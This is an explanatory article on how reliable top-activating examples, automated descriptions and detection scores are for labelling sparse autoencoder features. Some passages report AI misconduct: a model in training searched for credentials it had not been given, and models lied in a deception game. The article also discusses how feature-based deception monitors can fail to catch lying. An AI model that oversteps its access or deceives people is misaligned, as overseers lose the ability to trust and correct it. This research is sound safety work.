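# How reliable attribution heatmaps and top-activating examples are for interpreting sparse features

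## What is a sparse feature, and what would it mean to know what it computes?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. The network's internal activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers usually start by breaking it into smaller parts. Sparse features are one widely used kind of part. A second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns them from the first network's activity. They are called sparse because only a few are active on any given input. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active, draw heatmaps of the words or image regions behind its activity, and write a short label such as "legal text". How much trust such a label deserves depends a good deal on what researchers use it to claim.

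### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so after any layer the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention components move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process one token at a time, using a wide row of hidden units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce a single number.

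Researchers use sparse features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that these seem to be rare in large language models. Coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because no operation there singles out one coordinate. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

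Elhage and colleagues developed an explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, a readout for an overlapping concept picks up a little of it.

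*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two concepts stored in a single number. Suppose the concepts are legal text and cooking, and let h be 1 when a passage is only legal, −1 when it is only about cooking, and 0 when it is neither. A ReLU applied to h recovers "legal", and a ReLU applied to −h recovers "cooking". This fails only when a passage is both, because the two contributions cancel and h is 0 again. If each concept appears independently with probability p, both appear in a passage with probability p². At p = 1%, that is one passage in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99% of each concept's variance (exactly 1 − p/(1 − p)). A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are. Superposition therefore needs both rare concepts and a nonlinear step that filters out the interference.

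Small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the inputs were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

That result comes from toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't establish it, because they can also occur without superposition. If two concepts are stored at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both concepts even though the concepts' directions don't overlap. Researchers are also disputing again whether single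 neurons are really so polysemantic.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the activity at a token is a sum of a few overlapping directions, one can try to learn the directions from many examples of the activity. An SAE takes the activity x at one token, for instance the residual stream halfway through the model, and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than x. The vector x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those entries. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise, on average over a large corpus,

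‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty. It grows with the size of each activation and so pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its strength. An SAE could lower the penalty without making z any sparser by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one, or by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its column.

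Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took the second route with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained three SAEs on its middle-layer residual stream, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so a sizeable part of that activity can lie outside the features. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

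Each feature has an encoder direction, which is its row of W_enc, and a decoder direction, which is its column of W_dec. The SAE multiplies x by the encoder direction, coordinate by coordinate, sums the products and adds the feature's bias. If the result is positive, the feature fires, and the result is its activation. The SAE then adds the decoder direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it, and they note that either side may carry an interpretable signal independently of the other. The model normally runs without the SAE, so the decoder doesn't literally write into the residual stream during a normal run. But a researcher can subtract the decoder direction, scaled by the activation, from the residual stream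 and see what the later layers do without it.

The penalty above also lowers the activations of features that are plainly present. Other designs choose the active features differently. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged. Interpreting activations requires knowing which design produced them, because in a TopK SAE a feature's activation can drop to zero only because k others were larger, even if the input matches the feature as well as before.

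The loss above rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. The training doesn't involve concepts, and the loss doesn't take into account what the model does next. People or another language model name the features afterwards. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, therefore distinguishes features from concepts. It defines a concept as something with a description in words, and a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Barez and colleagues are stricter and reserve the word "feature" for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and matters causally to it. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs find real structure in a model at all, so it seems safer to use "feature" for the learned unit and leave open what, if anything, the unit tracks.

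### Three claims about one feature

Someone who labels a feature "legal text" could be making a claim about activation, that legal text makes the feature fire. They could also be making a claim about information, that the feature's activation can be used to tell whether a passage is legal. Or they could be making a claim about effect, that the feature's contribution changes later computation in some law-related way, for example by making "pursuant" a more likely next word. Each claim can be true without the others, but all three are true of a well-behaved feature, which is probably why people switch between them so easily.

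A feature that fires only on the word "hereinafter" would almost always fire in contracts or statutes, so "legal text" would be a fair description of what activates it. But the feature would be nearly useless for detecting legal text, because most legal passages do not contain the word. It might also have no effect if later layers get the same information from elsewhere in the residual stream.

In a corpus containing only contracts and text messages, a feature that fires on every text message and on no contract separates the two perfectly. Whenever the feature is inactive, the document is a contract. Yet legal text never activates the feature, and amplifying it need not produce legal prose.

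A feature with only the effect might fire on the word "draft" in any request, whether for a poem, an email or a lease, while its decoder direction makes "pursuant" and "hereby" more likely. Increasing its activation would make the model write in legal language, but its top-activating examples would still be a mix of requests, and nobody could use its activation to tell a request for a lease from a request for a poem.

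These cases are invented and tidier than real ones, but researchers do treat the claims separately, at least when they are careful. For a handful of features, including one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues used different tests to try to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) similarly divides explanation methods into input-based methods, which collect the text that activates a feature, and output-based methods, which list the words that its decoder direction promotes. Liu and Deng point out that even an accurate description of the activating text cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when someone suppresses the feature.

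Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels. At the first and lowest, the model's activity contains some trace of a concept. At the second, a stated type of decoder can read the concept out accurately. At the third, an analyst recovers the concept's actual direction. At the fourth, the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activity. At the fifth, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. They caution that each level does not necessarily imply the ones below it. For instance, information can be readable even when the underlying directions cannot be identified.

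Knowing what a feature computes would mean knowing which inputs activate it, which parts of those inputs are responsible, and how its activation changes what the rest of the model does, all well enough to predict untested cases. A label alone rarely provides this much information.

### Labels and the evidence for them

This imprecision matters because labels serve as more than captions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper that applied SAEs to language models, ended with the hope of a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Current uses are more modest, but they already depend on labels. In April 2026, Anthropic described in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) how it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It chose SAE features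 for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged any transcript on which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a calibration set. It then had to remove transcripts on which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.

Using feature labels to decide how to alter a model is riskier. An early version of the same model was searching for credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the searching decreased, often because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. An engineer who took the label to describe the feature's effect would have predicted more searching.

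In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a party game that players win by lying about their role, and every model lied at least once. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly did not activate during the lies. Adjusting more than 100 deception-labelled features in Llama 3.3 70B failed to stop the lying, although adjusting a banana feature in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The study is small and preliminary, with only two trials for some models, and it does not establish whether the labels were wrong or the lying depended on something else in the model. The features may well respond to text about deception rather than to the act of lying. Templeton and colleagues had warned of this when they reported their own deception features, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying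 are different.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) assigns the same label, deception, on quite different grounds. Its features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce the computation of a sublayer. The paper counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld a secret key. It then raised or lowered a feature by five times its activation and recorded it as a deception feature if the answer flipped, which yielded 112 such features. This is loose evidence of a feature's effect, since a feature that merely made the model more talkative might also pass. A monitor built from these features and one built from automatic text labels would both be called deception monitors, but they might agree on very little.

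Researchers use four kinds of evidence to decide what they can claim in a feature's label. Top-activating examples, the source of most labels, are the inputs in a chosen corpus on which the feature's activation is highest. An attribution heatmap colours each part of an input by how much it contributed to the activation, and the parts that contributed most may not be where the feature fires. In decoding, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a concept from the model's internal activity, often from many features at once. In interventions, they set a feature's activation to zero (ablation) or raise it (steering) and measure how the output changes.

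## What do a feature's top-activating examples show, and when do they mislead?

To find a feature's top-activating examples, a researcher runs the model over a large corpus, feeds its activity at every token into the SAE and records the feature's activation. The researcher then sorts the passages by their highest activation and keeps the first ten or twenty, with a few words of context around each peak. In the lists that Templeton and colleagues published, the shading behind each token ranges from white, where the feature is inactive, to orange, where it is strongest. Finally, the researcher, or now often a language model, reads the passages and writes down what they have in common.

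Top-activating examples can be very convincing. Among the top passages for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one mentions a park beside the bridge, another compares a different bridge's colour to the Golden Gate's, and a third is about travellers who must leave soon to see the bridge before sunset. The passages share almost nothing else, so it is hard to imagine a different label.

The method also requires no labelled data or theory of what the model represents. Researchers can apply it to any unit that outputs a number, and they may find things they hadn't thought to look for. They use it on images as well as text. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a paper on steering vision models, judged SAE features by "concept coverage", meaning how consistently one concept appears among the images that activate a feature most.

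Careful researchers also look at examples that activate the feature less strongly. Templeton and colleagues' online feature browser includes random samples from lower activation bands, which they made by dividing the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into equal intervals.

### Twenty examples out of twenty thousand

Suppose a feature fires on 20,000 tokens in a corpus, and 1,000 of those firings are in passages about chess. Suppose the top 20 firings, 0.1% of the total, all come from these passages. The label "chess" then fits every top example, but its specificity, the share of all firings that fit the label, is only 5%. A random sample of 20 firings would contain one from a chess passage on average, and about 36% of such samples (0.95²⁰) would contain none.

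Sampling from activation bands helps show how a feature's meaning varies with its strength, but it can misrepresent how common each meaning is. Suppose a feature fires 20,000 times, with a maximum activation of 10. The 1,000 firings on chess are all above 5, and the rest are all below 5. If a researcher cuts the activation range into ten equal bands and shows the same number of passages from each, half the passages will be about chess, even though chess accounts for only 5% of firings. Cutting the ranked list into ten groups of 2,000 firings instead gives the correct 5%, because the top group is half chess and the other nine contain none. Equal-width bands show how common each strength is only if the display also gives the number of firings in each band.

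In real features, weaker activations can cover different topics from the strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a news classifier that activates most strongly on atomic bombs and other nuclear weapons. It activates more weakly on troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq, and its theme seems to be international conflict in general. Another feature's top passages concern the Space Shuttle, while its weaker activations include some spacecraft and some unrelated text. The paper describes this pattern as common.

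Neither the top-activating examples nor a wider sample of a feature's activations can show its sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires on relevant text. If a feature seems to respond to chess, both leave out every chess passage on which it stayed at zero. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that scored above 0.9 on an automated interpretability test but had a measured sensitivity of zero on newly generated text, although the way the new passages began may explain the result for three of them.

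### One neuron in four corpora

A top-20 list also depends on what was in the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at the marker token that opens the input, a common way to get one vector for the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron.

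Neuron 221's top-activating examples from any one of three datasets would have supported a confident label, but the label would have been different each time. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the same, unmodified model, the top examples among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as talks over a new stadium for Everton or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

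To find out how general this was, they added a fourth corpus, a random subset of Wikipedia, and put together sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

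| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Top-activating sentences clearly share something that random sentences lack. But the shared pattern changed with the corpus, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was no evidence that BERT used that particular neuron to represent anything.

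Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers a narrow range of language. Sentences from the four corpora form separate clusters in BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one cluster can therefore be quite unlike those furthest along it in another.

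That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns. For this they point to the second cause, which is that BERT places similar sentences near each other. If one question about a song lyric lies far out along some direction, other questions about lyrics probably lie nearby and also rank in the top ten. The annotator then sees a theme that comes from the neighbourhood rather than the direction. In support, they found that the distances among a neuron's top ten sentences were more like those between close neighbours when annotators had found the neuron meaningful than when they hadn't.

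A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted without the most outlying 10% of questions.

The third cause is the annotators. The most sceptical of the six found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous found 1.6.

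The paper also includes some evidence that BERT does have meaningful directions. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, but almost none would have by chance. However, nobody could have identified those neurons from their top ten sentences.

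One shouldn't carry the percentages over to SAE features. BERT's coordinates take some value on every sentence, and nothing in training pushes them to be sparse. They are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to the MLP neurons described earlier, which makes it less surprising that random directions did equally well. A sparse feature is at zero most of the time. If it fires only 200 times in a corpus, its top 20 examples are a tenth of everything it does. Nor does every direction yield a pattern. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting the model's activity on counterexamples from its activity on examples of a concept, and they could not interpret any of these directions from the top-activating text. (Random controls designed for SAEs are a better test of how much patterns in the examples prove.)

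A sparse feature's top examples still depend on the corpus they come from. Templeton and colleagues collected their examples from text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. One feature fires especially reliably on that format, but its top examples include job interviews, a game character and a secretary. They reasonably label it as being about dialogue and assistants, but someone who saw only the examples could not have known that the feature is active in nearly every conversation the model has.

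Besides checking a second corpus, researchers can write inputs by hand that separate the rival labels. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The feature also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which ruled out a label specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out typos in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, so they broadened the label from typos in code to "errors in code". Each of these inputs could have refuted a label that fitted the previous ones, whereas five more top-activating passages probably would not have.

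### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking a label remains accurate. They collected about 1,000 activations for each of four features with simple labels, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, graded how well the label fitted each text. A grade of 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the activating text, 2 that the connection was loose or lay in the nearby context, 1 that it was vague or further away, and 0 that the label was irrelevant.

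Strong activations received high grades for all four features, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts, and it is unclear whether this is a generalisation of tunnels or an accident. The four features are not typical, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward labels. But they also graded random features and random neurons from the preceding layer, and the features were significantly more specific than the neurons.

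They suggest several reasons for the decline. Activation strength might track how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might have failed to separate two concepts, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. If the other landmarks are less central examples of what the feature represents, "Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow a label, but if they activate it only through interference, the label may be fine and a threshold would remove the noise.

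Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations. They report that rounding small values to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, which suggests the small values carry little information. They also say the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so a label's accuracy matters most for those.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post written soon after the paper came out, disagrees. It estimates by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the bridge feature's activations, and perhaps as few as 1%, are strong enough for the label to fit. By Anthropic's own grading, the text at the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that fits only extreme cases. It also objects that several of the paper's choices obscure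 the weak activations, including naming features after their top examples, sampling from evenly spaced bands and steering with ten times the maximum activation.

Part of this dispute is about whether to count firings or add up their activations. If the chess feature's 1,000 chess firings had an average activation of 7 and its other 19,000 firings averaged 0.5, chess would account for 5% of the firings but 42% of the total activation (7,000 out of 16,500). The SAE adds the decoder direction in proportion to the activation, so the share of total activation is a better measure of how much of the feature's contribution concerns chess. That supports Templeton and colleagues' view that a raw count of firings is too harsh. But 58% of the contribution would still come from the many weak firings that the label doesn't describe.

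How much a feature's weak activations matter depends on the use. Someone who steers a model by setting a feature to ten times its maximum has little reason to care what it does at a twentieth of its maximum, but someone building a monitor has to care. The post's example is shutting a system down whenever the code-error feature fires, which would produce far too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview used a high threshold of this kind. A threshold narrows the claim from "this feature fires on X" to "above this value, this feature fires on X", and samples from the upper bands can support the narrower claim.

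### Predicting activations from images

If top examples explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its activation on something new. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the image classifier Inception V1, before SAEs came into use. Inception V1 is a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each unit in the study was a feature map, the output of one filter across all positions. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

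Participants who saw photographs as the examples were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy fell to 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones for contrast.

These are good scores, but Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, and the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the experiment on 767 units from nine models, with more than 130,000 responses. At the extremes, participants scored about 80% with natural examples, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1. For two of the models, the experiment was then repeated with the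 same examples but with test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

Some of that drop was inevitable, because the two test images presumably became more alike in how much they activated the unit. But the 99th percentile is still very high. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the units' extreme activations formed a separate cluster, which would have made the harder test unfair, and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. The units that people predicted best at the extremes weren't reliably the ones they predicted best at lower activations, so a clear set of top examples is a poor guide to how well someone understands a unit's less extreme activations. These units are not sparse features, and the experiment would be worth repeating on SAEs.

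### Synthetic examples

Instead of searching a corpus, a researcher can construct an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. In feature visualization, an algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, with constraints that keep the result looking like an image. In principle, this avoids coincidental correlations in the corpus. If dogs and grass always occur together in the photographs, a synthetic image might show that the dog is enough to activate the unit.

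Synthetic images have helped people less than photographs. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. In Zimmermann and colleagues' harder test, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose visualizations were thoroughly misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from the noisy images produced during visualization. On photographs, the altered unit responds to feathers as before. During visualization, the circuit connects it to a different unit, and the picture shows a donut. They could do this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy at naming objects in photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a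 different network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in an ordinary network, where such circuits are not a concern. They synthesized an image to activate each class's output unit in an unmodified Inception V1, then fed the images back into the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a synthetic cat image was no more similar to that from cat photographs than to that from photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic image therefore activates the cat unit largely through a different path from the one cat photographs take.

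They also proved a general limit on how well a unit's activations can be predicted from its extremes. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on input x, and suppose a researcher knows only its highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, and the inputs that produce them. The researcher can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and will never be off by more than half the range. No other method using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently in between. For example, two units could both peak on the same photograph of a red bridge and both be zero on a blank image, while one responds at 90% of its maximum to all bridges and the other at 90% to everything red. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only ever rise as their inputs rise.

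The theorem is about guarantees, and a worst case can be rare. Participants who predict activations correctly 92% of the time have learned something from the extremes, at least about other extremes. Natural examples also give a researcher more information than the theorem allows, because there are many of them and they come from the kind of input the model normally receives. But a top-20 list samples only from near the maximum, so using it to interpret moderate activations assumes that the unit behaves similarly there. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

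Later work has tried to make the pictures more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activity in earlier layers has a similar distribution to that of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the chosen unit's activation. It gives more weight to the parts of that activity that contribute to the unit, so a picture for a unit that detects ears is less likely to include the grass behind an animal. The results are much easier to recognise. For a unit inside the network, however, the reference images are the image patches that activate it most, so the picture inherits any bias in the list of top examples.

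## Do descriptions written from examples predict when a feature fires?

A person needs a few minutes to read twenty passages and label a feature, and a large SAE has millions of features, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. One model reads a feature's examples and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and predicts which texts the feature fires on. The description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. The meaning of a high score depends largely on which texts the second model had to judge.

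### Simulation and detection

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure for neurons. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 used each description to guess the neuron's activation at every token in ten passages, five containing some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

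OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised each description based on how the neuron activated on them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the procedure to SAEs and simplified the prediction. Because a sparse feature is zero on almost every token, they reasoned that the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. In detection scoring, the second model reads a whole passage and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. They tested each feature on 100 passages where it fires, ten from each tenth of the ranked activations, and 100 where it doesn't. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features this way with an open model costs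 about $590, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation.

They also tried a variant called fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage carry marks and the second model judges whether the marks are in the right places. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. So the cheap methods agree with people about as well as the expensive one does. (None of the three suits a feature whose only clear pattern is in the words it promotes.)

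The research group EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers bus stops, while "the word stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

The examples that the first model reads affect which of these errors it makes. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top-activating examples were concise and good for ruling out passages where the feature didn't fire, but missed many of the weaker firings. Descriptions written from a sample of all firings covered more of them but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Researchers at the time commonly used top examples both to write descriptions and to score them, which would hide this difference.

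### A perfect score with 20% sensitivity

Sampling from all of a feature's firings fixes that problem but leaves another. Suppose a feature described as "chess" fires on 200 of the 1,000 chess passages in a corpus of a million passages, and on nothing else. The table compares the whole corpus with a typical detection test.

| | Corpus: fires | Corpus: does not fire | Test: fires | Test: does not fire |
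|---|---|---|---|---|
| About chess | 200 | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| Not about chess | 0 | 999,000 | 0 | 100 |

The description classifies all 200 test passages correctly. The feature fires only on passages that fit the description, so its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is 20%. A test like this usually misses the low sensitivity. The 800 passages the feature misses make up less than 0.1% of those on which it doesn't fire, so a random sample of 100 non-firing passages contains none of them about 92% of the time. Testing on 100 passages about chess would have revealed the problem, because the feature would have fired on only about 20.

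Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the same point about simulation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron might fire on "2000" and never on "2001", but be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random passages will include one about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the description can get a perfect score despite this error.

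They then tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% of all the neurons. For each description, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted it, and the neurons fired on 64% of these. GPT-3.5 also judged the text on which each neuron fired, and only 50% of that text fitted the description. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". Within this high-scoring group, the simulation score did not predict which descriptions did better on the new test (correlation −0.1).

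Those percentages are out of date because they concern neurons rather than sparse features, and the descriptions were written by a model from 2023. A stronger model would presumably write better descriptions, but it would not change which passages are in a test, so the chess feature above can still get a high detection score today.

### Would a second test give the same score?

A description's score also varies a good deal for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure each time: the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of a description. They calculated the fraction of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. This fraction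 would be near 1 if features kept their scores from one run to the next, and near 0 if the scores were mostly noise.

Rewording a description had little effect on detection scores, with agreement between wordings of 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models. Drawing different passages from the same corpus had a very large effect, with agreement between draws of only 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

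None of this was visible in the average scores. Across four corpora, the average detection score in one model stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the choices in the procedure did, so van der Ben and colleagues doubt that these scores can show that one SAE design is more interpretable than another. A score of 0.95 for one feature's description is an even weaker reason to choose that feature for a monitor.

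The fuzzing results are awkward because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, yet in this study rewording a description was enough to change which features did well on it (0.24 and 0.27). The small corpora are a reason for caution about the whole study. Each contained only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used. Rare features would have had few examples to draw from, so the draws may have differed more than they would in a larger corpus.

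### Scoring a feature without describing it

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the first model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by not using descriptions. They count a feature as interpretable if someone who has seen examples of it can tell activating passages from others, even if that person cannot describe the pattern.

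In the main test, the judge sees five passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. If four passages mention quantities such as "2000 kg" or "10 tons" and the other is about walking a dog, the intruder is obvious. The activating tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time.

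Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can probably run these trials in place of people. Another version, which takes much less compute, uses a small model to convert passages to vectors and checks whether activating passages lie close together. It agreed with the human results nearly as well (0.78).

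The test can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In one experiment, all five passages activated the feature, but four came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder came from the weakest tenth. If the feature only recorded whether one concept was present, finding the intruder would be a guess with a one-in-five chance of success. A language model found it 51% of the time, which fits the earlier evidence about weak activations.

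Intruder detection is a cleaner measure of whether a feature's firings have something in common. But the four activating passages still come from the feature's own firings, so the chess feature would get a perfect score. It would also be a mistake to treat any of these scores as a general measure of interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation scoring to SAEs for image models and found that the scores did not correlate with the standard interpretability measures for such SAEs, which did not correlate with one another either.

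### Measuring sensitivity with new text

Measuring sensitivity requires finding or writing text that should activate the feature. EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages from each description, and for a significant fraction of descriptions, none of the passages activated the feature. The cause could be the description, the language model's writing or the feature itself.

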